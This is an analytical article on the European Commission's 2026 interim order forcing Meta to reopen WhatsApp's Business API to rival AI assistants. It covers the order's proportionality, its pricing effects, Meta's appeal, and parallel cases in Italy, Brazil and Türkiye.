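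### Why the Commission rarely used the power

The defeat over IMS Health probably discouraged the Commission from ordering interim measures. Jones Day notes that the General Court set a high threshold for them in that case, and that the power then went unused. Interim measures are more common at national level, particularly in France, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force*. French law makes them easier to obtain because the authority can act to prevent serious and immediate harm to the complainant itself.

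Interim measures are also a lot of work, because the Commission has to go through most of the steps that lead to a final decision and then repeat them in the main case. In the WhatsApp proceedings, it sent Meta two statements of objections and then held an oral hearing on 5 May, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). The order came 120 days after the first statement. The same officials could have spent that time gathering evidence for the final decision.

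Commitments are an easier solution if the company is willing to cooperate, and a company that has offered them is less likely to appeal. The talks with Meta in May could have ended with commitments.

Critics have long complained that the Commission was too cautious about using interim measures. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* calls Meta's policy change an "ideal opportunity" to revive the power, in a case where the Commission could plausibly meet the conditions. Interim measures were also easier than usual to design and justify because Meta had announced the ban in writing, which left little dispute about what it had done, and the Commission could order it to restore the earlier terms.

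Ribera said the Commission would use interim measures again "if similar circumstances arise". Few cases will have such a clear starting point, because the Commission cannot order a company to return to its old terms if it has never given rivals access. It would have to design new terms during the investigation.

### What the decision of 9 June requires

The Commission ordered Meta to readmit general-purpose AI assistants to the WhatsApp Business API on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. Those terms included free service messages, according to MLex's summary of the full decision. Meta had five working days to comply.

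The order covers every rival general-purpose assistant. A company does not need to have complained to the Commission or been on WhatsApp before the ban. Ribera said on the day that free access was for "existing ones as well as solutions that are still being developed". A startup founded in 2027 could get free access if the order is still in force.

The order lasts until the Commission adopts a final decision or, according to Ribera, until June 2029 at the latest. Article 8 requires a fixed period, but the Commission can renew the order if that is necessary and appropriate, so free access could continue past June 2029 if the investigation were still open. Ribera hopes to finish before then.

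If Meta disobeys the order intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its turnover in the previous business year. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force Meta to comply. Meta's turnover in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the maximum fine would be about $20 billion and the maximum daily penalty about $27 million.

These sanctions are for disobeying the order. The Commission could impose them without first proving that the ban or the fee was an abuse.

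The daily penalty is also far larger than what Meta could earn by charging its rivals. If one million people each received ten replies a day from rival assistants, the lowest March fee would bring Meta €490,000 a day. So Meta would have no financial reason to keep charging if it expected the Commission to enforce the order.

### Could the market tip towards one assistant?

A market tips when one company's lead starts to reinforce itself, so that competitors can no longer catch up even with a good product. A company can gain users without this happening. Suppose that each month, a million Europeans start using an AI assistant, and 60% of them choose Meta AI because it is the only one in WhatsApp. If that share stays constant, competitors still attract 400,000 new users a month when the Commission makes its final decision. But if Meta AI's growth makes it more attractive, and its share of new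 users rises by one percentage point a month, that share reaches 95% by the end of the third year. Competitors then get only 50,000 new users a month, and reopening WhatsApp may come too late.

The Commission fears something like the second scenario. Its press release describes "a key moment in time" at which small companies and newcomers can still challenge large ones. According to Steptoe, the Commission reasons that the advantages of early access to WhatsApp may be impossible to neutralise later.

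An assistant's lead might plausibly reinforce itself. People's questions can help a company improve its product. An assistant that remembers a user's family, work and earlier requests becomes harder to replace. More users can also attract investors, who then pay for better models.

But the effect is probably weaker than in messaging. The user in Lyon needs WhatsApp because her family is there, but she can use any assistant without persuading them to use it too. She can also ask two assistants the same question and compare the answers. The argument about data is also uncertain, because Meta denied in December 2025 that it was then training its model on Italian users' interactions.

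There is also little public evidence that the market was already tipping towards Meta AI. Figures from Italy show that most people did not use it despite its prominent place in the app. But those figures date from before the ban took full effect, so they do not show how Meta AI would do without rivals on WhatsApp.

Neither the Commission nor Ribera gave market shares or growth rates for AI assistants in their June statements. Ribera did mention that Europe has about 6,700 AI startups, but many of them make specialised products rather than general-purpose assistants, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the assistant market is tipping.

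### The largest assistants grew elsewhere

The best evidence against urgency is that the leading assistants entered the market without WhatsApp. ChatGPT had been available for two years when it joined WhatsApp, and Copilot and Perplexity for well over a year. By the time of the ban, only a tiny share of ChatGPT's users used it on WhatsApp.

When the Commission ordered Google to open Android to competing assistants in July 2026, it said that Google's position in AI and mobile devices made its assistant, Gemini, "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices", as Hausfeld reports. If Gemini has the best chance of leading on mobile devices, the risk of that market tipping towards Meta AI looks smaller.

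The two concerns are compatible if the Commission means that the owners of popular platforms will divide the market, with Google leading on Android and Meta on WhatsApp, while independent assistants struggle to reach people on either. This explains the Commission's policy better than a prediction that Meta AI will overtake all its rivals. It also makes the WhatsApp order look less decisive, since reopening one platform would solve only part of the problem.

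ChatGPT's success does not prove that a newcomer could succeed in the same way today. It launched in November 2022, when there were few comparable products, and its novelty brought it a lot of publicity. A company that launches an assistant in 2026 has to persuade people to try it when they already have ChatGPT or Gemini on their phones. Being available in a messaging app people already use, with nothing to install, would help that company more than it would have helped OpenAI.

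### How much did small providers depend on WhatsApp?

The best public evidence that AI assistants depend on WhatsApp concerns Luzia, and most of it comes from the Italian case. Luzia's maker reported in that case that it lost more than half of the assistant's monthly users when it tried to move them to its own app.

Meta replied that people already used Luzia more in that app than on WhatsApp. Both could be right. The app may account for most of the activity because the keenest users install it, while most people still first try the assistant on WhatsApp. In that case, the ban would hurt Luzia's growth more than its current use.

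Poke depended on messaging apps by design, so losing WhatsApp meant redesigning the product for Europe or relying on less popular apps. But Poke was new to Europe and also had iMessage in the United States, so its maker might have stayed in business even if it gave up on European users.

The evidence is therefore good for one company and suggestive for another, which is a narrow basis for a claim about the whole market. Still, Meta counted fewer than ten accounts in the EU that its new terms affected, and some of those belonged to OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. With so few small providers on WhatsApp, losing even two would remove much of the competition there.

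The Commission also has to consider companies that do not exist yet. These companies have no record of lost users, so the Commission can only estimate how many would have entered the market. Article 8 allows this to some extent because it refers to a risk of damage rather than damage that has already happened.

### Why a final decision might come too late

EU competition investigations into technology companies can take many years. The Commission opened formal proceedings in *Google Shopping* in November 2010 and did not reach a decision until June 2017. If the WhatsApp investigation took as long, it would end in mid-2032.

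Suppose a startup gets most of its users through WhatsApp and has enough money for 18 months. It loses access, its growth stops, and investors refuse to give it more money. Three years later, the Commission rules that the ban was illegal and fines Meta. The fine goes into the EU budget, so the startup gets none of it. Its owners can sue Meta for damages in a national court and may recover their money, but that does not bring the competitor back to the market, because by then the product has gone, the engineers have found other jobs and the users have moved to Meta AI.

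The Commission's strongest argument for urgency is that Europe could lose small competitors during the investigation. The argument holds even if the market would not tip, provided that some of these companies would probably close or leave and that competition would be noticeably weaker without them. Ribera made the first point when she referred to "a risk of companies being forced to leave the market".

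The second point needs more support. Other startups could replace those that shut down, as often happens in a young industry, but they would face the same obstacle as long as WhatsApp stayed closed to them, or open only at the March prices. The Commission can reasonably say that the harm would continue until that obstacle was removed.

The Commission issued the order nearly five months after the ban took full effect. It spent most of that time giving Meta a chance to defend itself, and Meta changed its policy halfway through. One could object that the delay shows the Commission did not treat the matter as urgent, but a faster order would have been easier for Meta to challenge on the ground that it had not had a fair hearing.

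### Was free access proportionate?

Ribera defended the order as a light burden. "We just ask Meta to go back to what they were doing by themselves," she told reporters, adding that it required no new engineering. Her point about engineering is convincing, because Meta was already giving rivals free access for a month when the Commission issued its order.

The commercial burden is harder to judge. Meta had charged for conversations with assistants until November 2024, less than a year before it announced the ban. The Commission therefore restored the cheapest terms AI assistants had ever had on the API. This was reasonable because they were the last terms before the suspected abuse, but Meta can fairly say that free access was not long-standing.

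Three years is also a long time to fix a price in this market. Fewer than ten EU accounts fell under the ban in 2025. If just 1% of Europe's 6,700 AI startups launched an assistant on WhatsApp, there would be 67 more. Meta would have to carry their messages for free, even if its costs rose.

Schrepel writes that no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set the price of access at zero. In IMS Health, for example, the Commission let the company collect royalties, with independent experts to set them if the two sides could not agree. It could have looked for a similar compromise with Meta, but each of the obvious options had drawbacks:

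| Alternative | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A fee based on Meta's costs | Meta would not have to carry messages at a loss | The Commission would have to examine those costs before it could act |
| The March fee, held in a blocked account until the final decision | The winner of the case would get the money | Rivals would still have to find the money every month |
| Free access for small companies only | OpenAI and Microsoft would pay for their messages | The Commission would have to decide which companies count as small |

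The blocked account would have helped startups little. A startup with 10,000 users who each received 300 replies a month would have had to set aside €147,000 a month at the lowest March rate, or about €5.3 million over three years. Many young companies could not set aside that much, even if they were sure of getting it back.

Free access for small companies only is the more serious alternative. The Commission bases its argument for urgency on small companies and newcomers, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI would leave the market if it had to pay Meta. A narrower order would also have addressed part of Meta's complaint, quoted by Chan, that the order was "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The Commission could reply that ChatGPT and Copilot also give WhatsApp users a choice, and that Meta's ban did not distinguish between large and small rivals.

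Ordering access unnecessarily would do less harm than waiting when access was needed. If Meta did nothing wrong, the order will have cost it up to three years of fees from a handful of companies, a small amount for a business of its size. If Meta did break the law and the Commission had waited, some of Meta's rivals might have closed for good. Meta would find it difficult to recover the lost fees, because the EU has to pay damages only for sufficiently serious breaches of the law. But its loss would still be mainly financial, and EU law does not normally treat financial harm as irreparable.

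Meta's argument has become stronger since June, however. In June, rival assistants got the same price as other businesses, but since October those businesses have had to pay for service messages beyond a monthly allowance. As worded, the order keeps the old terms for AI assistants, so OpenAI would still be able to send service messages for free when an airline would have to pay for them.

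## What has the order achieved, and could the courts annul it?

The order has helped bring at least two assistants, ChatGPT and Poke, back to WhatsApp in the EEA, and Meta does not charge them for service messages. But Meta now charges other businesses for these messages, which makes its complaint about subsidies stronger than it was in June. The General Court could still annul the order. The most likely grounds are that the Commission had too little evidence of irreparable damage, or that it went too far by making access free. The court might not rule until after the order expires.

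### Which assistants returned?

Poke's maker acted first, telling MLex two days after the order that the assistant would again be available on WhatsApp in Europe (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action against Meta*).

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July, almost six months after it left. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports that the chatbot accepts text, images and voice messages, and can generate images. People can use it without an account, or link an existing account to sync their chat history.

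OpenAI decides who can use ChatGPT on WhatsApp by the country code of their phone number. Someone with a French number should therefore be able to use it even in London, but a British number doesn't work, even in Lyon.

OpenAI could have returned sooner. Meta had suspended the fee two months earlier, and Meta's deadline for complying with the order passed on 16 June. OpenAI may have needed time to relaunch a service it had shut down, or been unwilling to do so for one free month. Either way, the delay fits the other evidence that WhatsApp was useful to OpenAI but not vital. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was also launching ChatGPT on two other apps, Kakao in South Korea and Viber in other markets.

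There is no clear public evidence that Copilot, Perplexity or Luzia has returned. Of the three, Luzia would be the best test of the order's effect, because its maker depended heavily on WhatsApp and the Commission justified the order mainly by the danger to small companies. Ribera hoped that many of Europe's AI startups would "seize the opportunity", but the two assistants known to have returned both belong to American companies.

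### Has Meta complied?

Steptoe noted shortly after the deadline that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access. Meta's pricing page for AI Providers, updated on 15 October, indicates that it has. AI Providers can send service messages to users in all 30 EEA countries, and Meta has not charged for these messages since 13 May. ChatGPT's return suggests that the access works in practice.

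Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that some users had complained of losing access to their WhatsApp accounts after receiving a message from ChatGPT. It suggested that spam detection or verification problems might be the cause, but neither Meta nor OpenAI had commented. Frequent suspensions would discourage people from trying rival assistants, and the Commission would then have to ask whether Meta was really giving those assistants access to WhatsApp. But a few unexplained cases are not enough to show a breach of the order.

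Meta has kept the ban in its contract, however, so it could enforce the ban again, or bring back the fee, as soon as the order ends. This makes it riskier for makers of rival assistants to build a product around WhatsApp.

### The charge on other businesses

On 1 July 2026, three weeks after the order, Meta announced that it would start charging businesses for service messages. The charge took effect on 1 October. In each country, Meta priced service messages the same as utility messages (such as order confirmations) and login codes, with no volume discounts. It also began charging for utility messages that businesses send during the 24-hour customer service window. Those messages had been free since July 2025.

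At an illustrative price of two cents per message, an airline whose luggage bot sends 100,000 service messages a month would pay about €2,000 for them. OpenAI pays nothing if ChatGPT sends the same number to users in the EEA.

Meta said it made the change so that prices would reflect the value of the messages to businesses. The change also helps Meta argue that the order favours its rivals, but this was probably not the main reason, because the charge applies worldwide and the order covers only the EEA. Meta had wanted to earn more from business messaging since well before the dispute. It also launched its own Business Agent on the day it announced the charge, which raises the cost of using another company's AI to answer customers.

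The new prices have made it an advantage to be classed as an AI Provider in the EEA. In October 2025, the maker of a maths tutor would have wanted Meta to treat it as an ordinary business, because AI Providers faced a ban. Now it would save money as an AI Provider. An airline might be tempted to present its luggage bot as a general-purpose assistant to save money too. Meta's contract lets Meta alone decide which companies are AI Providers, so disputes about the definition could continue even while access is free.

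### Does "the same terms" mean free or equal?

The European Commission ordered Meta to restore access on "the same terms and conditions" as before 15 October 2025. Until then, AI assistants could send service messages for free, like every other business. Free access and equal treatment therefore meant the same thing under the order until Meta began charging the other businesses.

On the first interpretation, assistants pay nothing until the order ends, whatever Meta charges other businesses. The wording supports this, since the Commission described the earlier access as "notably free of charge" and required Meta to maintain those terms until the final decision. MLex's summary of the full decision also lists free service messages among the conditions that Meta must restore.

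On the second interpretation, the old terms put AI companies in the same position as any other customer, with the same risk that Meta would raise its prices. Meta had changed what it charged businesses in November 2024 and July 2025, so nobody using the WhatsApp Business API could count on prices staying the same. In her June remarks, Ribera compared the assistants' earlier access to that of other businesses, such as online travel agents. If the aim is to undo discrimination against rivals, equal treatment would be enough.

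The first interpretation is the stronger reading of the order, and Meta appears to follow it, since it does not charge AI Providers in the EEA. The second may be a better basis for a permanent solution. A startup with 10,000 users who each receive 300 replies a month would send 3 million messages. At 0.68 US cents each, the price Meta charged businesses in Brazil for utility messages in July, it would owe about $20,000 a month, or $2 per user. At the lowest March fee for AI Providers, it would owe €147,000 a month. Ordinary European prices may be higher than Brazilian ones, but equal treatment could still be much cheaper than the fee the Commission rejected.

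Even $2 per user could be too much for a free assistant that earns little from advertising. The Commission could therefore still find in its final decision that an equal price shuts out some rivals, but it would need more evidence than it needed against the March fee.

### Do European companies subsidise OpenAI?

Meta was only partly right when it complained in June, in the statement quoted by Chan, that European businesses were subsidising free access for OpenAI and other large companies. Businesses paid for promotions and other template messages, but their service messages were also free, so an airline and OpenAI were charged the same for the same kind of message. Since October, the airline has had to pay for messages that OpenAI can send for free.

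That is unequal treatment, but European businesses subsidise OpenAI only if they pay more because OpenAI pays nothing. If Meta raises the airline's prices to recover the cost of carrying ChatGPT's messages, the airline helps to pay for ChatGPT. If Meta already charges the airline as much as it profitably can, a further increase would lose Meta business, so its shareholders bear the cost instead. Meta has not published the figures that would show which case is closer to the truth.

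Ribera did not directly address the subsidy argument in her prepared remarks. The closest she came was to say that Meta only had to return to its own earlier practice, and that the order would also help small companies and startups. That was a good answer in June, but it is less convincing now that Meta has changed its practice towards other businesses. The Commission may eventually have to explain why a company as large as OpenAI should pay less than a small hotel.

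Poke's maker, one of the complainants, has suggested a possible compromise. It told MLex that it was open to "reasonable" charges and would prefer to pay per user rather than per message. The company would then know what each customer costs, and would not pay more when its assistant sends several short messages to complete a task. Meta would bear the risk that some users write far more than others, though it could reduce that risk by setting a generous limit on messages per user.

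### Meta's appeal

Meta filed its appeal with the General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) first reported the appeal on 17 August and described the case as a test of the Commission's rare use of interim measures.

Slaughter and May's announcement does not give the case number or the grounds of appeal. It also does not mention a request to suspend the order, so it is unclear whether Meta has made one. Meta's pricing page still offered free access in mid-October, so the order evidently still applied then despite the appeal.

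An appeal to the General Court does not suspend a Commission decision. To have the order suspended before the judgment, Meta would have to apply to the court's president and show that its appeal raises a serious argument and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The president would also weigh Meta's interests against those of its rivals and the public. Even if the president suspended the order, the court could still uphold it later.

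Annulment would mean the order was unlawful from the start. Meta could then charge its rivals again or ban them, unless another legal duty prevented this or the Commission issued a new order without the same fault. The main investigation would continue either way.

Meta would probably find it difficult to get a suspension. Its clearest loss is money from a few AI companies, which is not normally irreparable. It could argue that chatbots endanger WhatsApp's systems, but it voluntarily gave them free access in May. Meta also used most of the two months and ten days a company has to challenge a decision, which doesn't help its case. IMS Health did win a suspension, but it had never given the competitors in its case access.

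Without a suspension, even a successful appeal might come too late to matter much. The General Court took more than four years to rule on Google's appeal in *Google Shopping*. If it took as long here, it would decide in late 2030, more than a year after the order is due to expire. The court can expedite urgent cases, and an appeal against an interim order is a natural candidate. Even a late judgment would clarify how far the Commission can go in future cases.

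### How closely will the court review the order?

The General Court decides questions of law for itself, including whether *Android Auto* applies to the WhatsApp Business API. It defers more to the Commission on complex economic assessments, such as whether a market is likely to tip. But judges must still check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusions, as the Court of Justice held in *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case.

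The lower standard of proof for interim measures also helps the Commission, because Meta might show that the purpose of the API is open to debate and still lose the appeal.

The court normally judges a decision by the facts that existed when the Commission adopted it. Meta therefore can't win simply by pointing out that it began charging other businesses in October, nor can the Commission defend the order by pointing to ChatGPT's return in July. Meta could still ask the Commission to change the order because circumstances have changed, or use the new prices to argue for a suspension.

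### Which findings are most vulnerable?

The finding of irreparable damage looks most open to attack. Steptoe expects Meta to argue that there was no urgency and no risk that the market would reach a tipping point. There is little public evidence that the market was moving towards Meta AI, although the full decision may rest on confidential figures. Meta could add that rivals already had free access when the Commission issued the order on 9 June. The Commission has a reasonable reply, since that access was due to end within days and Meta had promised nothing permanent.

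The free-access requirement is the next most vulnerable part of the order. An interim order may not go further than necessary, and the Commission had never before set a price of zero in such a case. Poke's willingness to pay something suggests that a moderate fee might have protected at least one small rival. The Commission can answer that it had no time to work out a fair fee and the previous price was the safest temporary choice. The judges could annul all or part of the order, but they could not set a new fee themselves.

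If the court held that the Commission had to prove indispensability, the finding of abuse and much of the main case would probably fail. This is less likely than a defeat over urgency or price, because *Android Auto* already lifts that requirement for platforms built for third parties. The finding of dominance seems the least likely to be overturned, given how many Europeans use WhatsApp and how hard it is to leave.

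### The main investigation and the United States

The main investigation was still open when the Commission issued the order in June, and there has been no public sign of a final decision since. Ribera promised that the Commission would consider all of Meta's arguments.

The order makes it easier for the Commission to take its time, because rivals keep their access while it investigates. A longer investigation helps the Commission gather better evidence, but it also means Meta has to provide free access for longer under a decision based on provisional findings. The two sides could still settle the case through commitments.

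The American government's response to the order is harder to establish. In February, Bloomberg's *Meta Hit by EU Warning to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026) said that the Commission's objections could add to tensions with the Trump administration over the regulation of American technology companies, but this was a journalist's assessment, not a government statement. The administration would also find it awkward to present the case as European protectionism, because two American assistants, ChatGPT and Poke, have benefited from the order.

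## What did Italy, Brazil and Türkiye do about the same terms?

Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival assistants months before the Commission acted, and Türkiye's authority ordered Meta to give rivals access in May 2026. The Italian and Brazilian orders did not set a price, and Meta introduced a fee in both countries. As of October 2026, rivals can send service messages for free in the EEA and Türkiye but have to pay in Brazil. Italy's authority also dropped an older complaint about how Meta built its own assistant into WhatsApp, without ruling on it.

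### Italy's original case: tying

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) opened case A576 on 22 July 2025, almost three months before Meta announced the ban. A week later, its officials inspected the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary with the help of the financial police, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta* (2025).

The authority suspected Meta of tying Meta AI to WhatsApp. Two of the points it would have had to establish look fairly easy to prove. Meta AI is a separate product, since Meta also offers it on its own website, and people could not get WhatsApp without it, since they could not delete the icon.

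The likely effect on competitors is harder to establish, because nobody has to use Meta AI and anyone can install ChatGPT. EU judges rejected a similar objection in 2007, when they upheld the Commission's decision against Microsoft for including a free media player in Windows. But that player was on nearly every PC, which gave film and music companies a reason to favour its format. An assistant gains less from being on everyone's phone, because its answers do not depend on which assistant other people have.

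AGCM therefore relied on a different mechanism, in which Meta AI's answers may become more useful as a person tells it more, until she would lose something by switching to a competitor. This is plausible for regular users, but Meta AI had few of them in Italy, so its prominent position had not yet locked in most of the people who saw it.

The telecoms operators WindTre, Fastweb and Telecom Italia and the consumer association Codici asked to join the case in August and September. OpenAI and the makers of Luzia and Poke asked only in December, after the Italian Competition Authority had added the ban to the case. The assistant makers were apparently more worried about losing access to WhatsApp than about Meta AI's better placement in it.

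### How Italy added the ban

On 25 November 2025 the authority widened the case to cover refusal of access, using the test from *Android Auto*. It also objected that Meta had cut off existing business partners without a good reason, which in its view could by itself restrict competition.

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) was mainly concerned that people would get used to the only assistant left in WhatsApp. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority opens procedure for the adoption of interim measures* (2025) cites consumers' reluctance to change their habits. In its full decision, the authority added that Meta AI would have exclusive access to 37 million Italian WhatsApp users, more than half the country's population, and could learn from their conversations. It called these training opportunities practically unrepeatable because the technology was developing so fast.

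The argument about habits is stronger than the one about training because it depends only on a period without alternatives, which the ban would have created. The training argument also depends on Meta using the conversations for training, which Meta denied doing in Italy at the time. The authority cited estimates that the EU's generative AI market would grow from $4.4 billion in 2024 to $11.7 billion in 2026. Such growth makes an early loss of users more harmful to competitors, but it also means they can find many new users elsewhere.

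In November the authority considered two interim measures, one to suspend the new terms and one to stop Meta from making its assistant even more prominent in WhatsApp. On 24 December it announced only the suspension, in AGCM's *A576* (2025). Meta could keep the "Ask" button and the other Meta AI features it had added since July.

The authority adopted its order 27 days after opening the interim procedure, while the Commission took 187 days from opening its investigation. The authority already had a case file on Meta AI, and it gave Meta seven days to submit a written defence, followed by a hearing on 16 December. The Commission took longer partly because Meta replaced the ban with a fee during the procedure. The delay benefited rivals because the Commission's order also dealt with the fee.

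### Meta's response in Italy

Meta called the Italian order "fundamentally flawed" and repeated that chatbots had strained its systems (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). It also said it would appeal (Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts, *WhatsApp ordered to suspend policy on AI chatbots in Italy*, 2025). There is no public record of a judgment.

In the meantime Meta complied as narrowly as it could, keeping the worldwide ban but exempting WhatsApp users whose phone numbers had an Italian country code. Assistants still could not answer people in Italy who used foreign numbers.

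It is unclear which companies used the exception. PPC Land lists ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity as losing access in the EEA outside Italy, but OpenAI's help page gives 15 January 2026 as the end date for ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

A month after that date, on 16 February, Meta introduced its Italian fee of €0.0572 per service message, or about $0.0691 according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. The Italian authority had ordered Meta to suspend the exclusion, but the authority's announcement did not mention a price, so Meta could argue that it was complying even though few providers of a free assistant could have afforded the fee. The authority did not publicly challenge the fee before the Commission took over.

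### What became of the tying claim?

The Commission extended its investigation to Italy on 15 April 2026. The Italian authority lost jurisdiction as a result and ended its proceedings, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026). The authority announced this on 8 June, one day before the Commission ordered free access for the whole EEA, including Italy.

The Italian authority closed the entire case, including the tying claim. It explained that the Commission was now investigating "the same issue" in Italy, according to *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (Armellini, 2026). But when the Commission announced the extension in April, it described an investigation into rivals' access to WhatsApp and did not mention Meta AI's installation in the app.

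When the Commission opens a case, a national authority loses its powers only over that case. If the Commission's case is limited to access, Italy could arguably have continued investigating the tying claim. It may have preferred to leave everything to the Commission, with which it had worked since the start, or the Commission's case may cover more than the Commission announced. No authority in the EU is publicly pursuing the tying claim.

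This matters even while rivals have free access, because the Commission's order leaves Meta AI's better position within WhatsApp unchanged.

The Italian authority had also set itself a deadline of 31 December 2026 to finish, whereas the Commission has no deadline. Without the transfer, the Italian authority might have ruled on both claims by that date.

### Brazil's order

Two companies that make AI assistants, Elcano (Luzia) and Brainlogic AI (Zapia), complained to Brazil's competition authority, the Administrative Council for Economic Defense (CADE), on 21 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, three days before existing assistants had to leave WhatsApp, CADE's investigating office, the General Superintendence, opened an inquiry into a suspected abuse of dominance (CADE, 2026) and ordered Meta to suspend the ban. CADE's tribunal hears appeals against the Superintendence's decisions.

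The case that WhatsApp was dominant was simpler in Brazil than in Europe. WhatsApp had more than 150 million users in Brazil, and PPC Land puts it on 99% of the country's smartphones. Elcano and Brainlogic said that most of their Brazilian users reached them through WhatsApp, although both companies also had apps and websites.

The Superintendence thought a total ban looked disproportionate when Meta AI would stay on WhatsApp, because a dominant company should choose the means that restrict competition least (Gomes, 2026, *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*). It treated this as a further sign that the complaint was plausible.

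Urgency is also easier to prove under Brazilian law than under EU law. CADE can act to prevent harm that is difficult to repair, or to keep a future ruling from becoming useless, while the Commission must show a risk of irreparable damage to competition.

Meta's defence in Brazil was more specific than its public statements in Europe. It said that it let businesses send service messages for free because it expected them to send paid messages too. Chatbots sent only the free messages. Meta also repeated its complaint about the extra support work.

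Meta denied that the change could do lasting damage. It had promised that, until April 2026, the departing assistants could post an automatic reply directing people to their other channels. It also argued that the order was dangerous because continued chatbot traffic could interrupt WhatsApp's service. The Superintendence found nothing in the file to support the claim about interruptions.

### The Brazilian courts

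Meta told CADE on 16 January that it was revising its terms to let chatbots use the WhatsApp Business API. Within a week, however, a federal court in Brasília suspended CADE's order at Meta's request. MLex also reported the ruling in *Meta wins ruling to lift CADE's block on WhatsApp's AI chatbot terms*. Meta had already appealed to CADE's tribunal, but that type of appeal does not suspend an order. According to CADE, Meta argued that the appeal would be of little use if the order applied in the meantime.

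The court's suspension was due to last until the tribunal ruled. On 3 March 2026 the judge re-examined the case and revoked the suspension. She found the order reasonable and proportionate, and said courts should defer to CADE's expertise. The revocation made little practical difference because the tribunal decided the appeal the next day.

The tribunal upheld the order unanimously. According to CADE, the tribunal reasoned that the order only kept things as they were before the new terms and would not seriously harm WhatsApp. It also pointed to the proceedings in Italy and at the Commission. Meta's Brazilian fee took effect on 11 March, a week after the ruling and on the same day as the fee in most of the EEA.

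Brazil's Superintendence seems to have anticipated something like this fee. Its order suspended the ban and also barred Meta from introducing new terms that could have "wholly or partially similar effects", even indirectly. If the fee priced rivals out, it could breach the order even if Meta did not restore the ban. The Italian authority's announcement contains no such condition.

CADE found that Meta had failed to comply. On 23 April its tribunal unanimously rejected Meta's challenge to an infringement notice and kept a daily fine in place until Meta could prove full compliance, according to CADE's *Ata da 264ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026). The minutes do not describe the breach. Given the timing, the notice most likely concerns the fee, but it could also concern the weeks before Meta reopened access.

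Meta's pricing page still listed Brazil as a paid market on 15 October. The public record does not show whether Meta kept the fee and accepted the fine, satisfied CADE, or obtained relief from a court.

### What rivals pay in Brazil

Meta's reported rate for AI Providers in Brazil is $0.0625 per service message, about nine times the $0.0068 that Meta quoted in July 2026 for delivering a utility message there.

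In July one could still object that these were different kinds of message. Since 1 October, though, Meta has charged ordinary businesses the utility rate for service messages too. If neither rate has changed, a shop and an AI assistant in Brazil now pay very different prices for the same kind of message:

| Service messages to Brazilian users | Ordinary business (0.68 cents) | AI Provider (6.25 cents) |
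|---|---|---|
| One user, ten replies a day for 30 days | $2.04 | $18.75 |
| 10,000 such users | $20,400 | $187,500 |

The table leaves out the ordinary business's monthly allowance of 1,000 free messages, which hardly affects the second row.

The change also weakens Meta's defence. Meta told CADE that chatbots were a problem because they sent only free messages, but other businesses now pay for service messages. An assistant that paid the ordinary rate would contribute to WhatsApp's costs with every reply. Meta could still claim that assistants need more technical support, but it would have to explain why that support costs eight times as much as delivering the message.

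Meta's Business Agent is also cheaper, at 4–5 US cents per reply including the AI model, though it is built for the narrower job of customer service. An AI Provider in Brazil would spend about 8–15 cents per reply, based on Meta's estimates of what other companies' models cost. Both prices apply in Brazil at the same time, unlike in Europe.

The Brazilian fine may be too small to change Meta's mind. The Superintendence set it at R$250,000 a day, or about $50,000 at five reais to the dollar. Meta would earn that much from 800,000 service messages at the reported rate. That would be ten replies each to 80,000 people, about one in every 1,900 Brazilian WhatsApp users. The Commission's maximum daily penalty is about $27 million, more than 500 times as large.

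Keeping rivals out could also be worth more to Meta than the fee. If the fee discouraged every assistant from returning, Meta would earn nothing from it and still have to pay the fine, but Meta AI would have no competition inside Brazil's main messaging app.

### Türkiye's order

The Turkish Competition Authority's board decided on 14 May 2026 to open a full investigation and impose an interim measure, and announced both decisions on 5 June. The investigation covers the exclusion of rivals and also the integration of Meta AI into WhatsApp, a subject that Italy abandoned three days later. The authority will examine whether Meta uses WhatsApp's large network to favour its own assistant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta*.

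Türkiye's interim measure deals only with exclusion. Meta must let general-purpose assistants operate on WhatsApp under conditions that do not hamper them "de facto and economically" (Turkish Competition Authority, *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure*, 2026). By mid-May, Meta had already replaced a ban with a fee in Italy, the rest of the EEA and Brazil, and the Commission had objected. The word "economically" was an obvious precaution against Meta doing the same in Türkiye.

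The Turkish wording does not require free access, so Meta could have tried a low fee and argued that assistants could afford it. Instead, it opened WhatsApp to them for free on 15 October. It had never charged them in Türkiye.

Meta does not name the decision behind this change, but it was almost certainly the Turkish order. Meta may have complied on time despite the five-month delay, because the authority gave it one month from the day it received the reasoned decision, which often follows some time after the decision itself. If Meta used the whole month, it received the reasoned decision in mid-September.

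This urgent relief was slow to reach rivals. An assistant that wanted to reach Turkish users had to wait nine months after the ban took full effect, compared with four months for free access in the EEA.

### Access by country

As of 15 October, Meta listed only the 30 EEA countries, Brazil and Türkiye as places where it admits AI Providers. Other authorities may be looking at the terms, but an investigation without an order would not put a country on the list.

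| Authority | Legal theory | Main dates | Remedy | Price for rivals in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (AGCM) | Tying, later also refusal of access | Opened July 2025, order December 2025, closed June 2026 | Suspension of the ban | Free, under the Commission's order |
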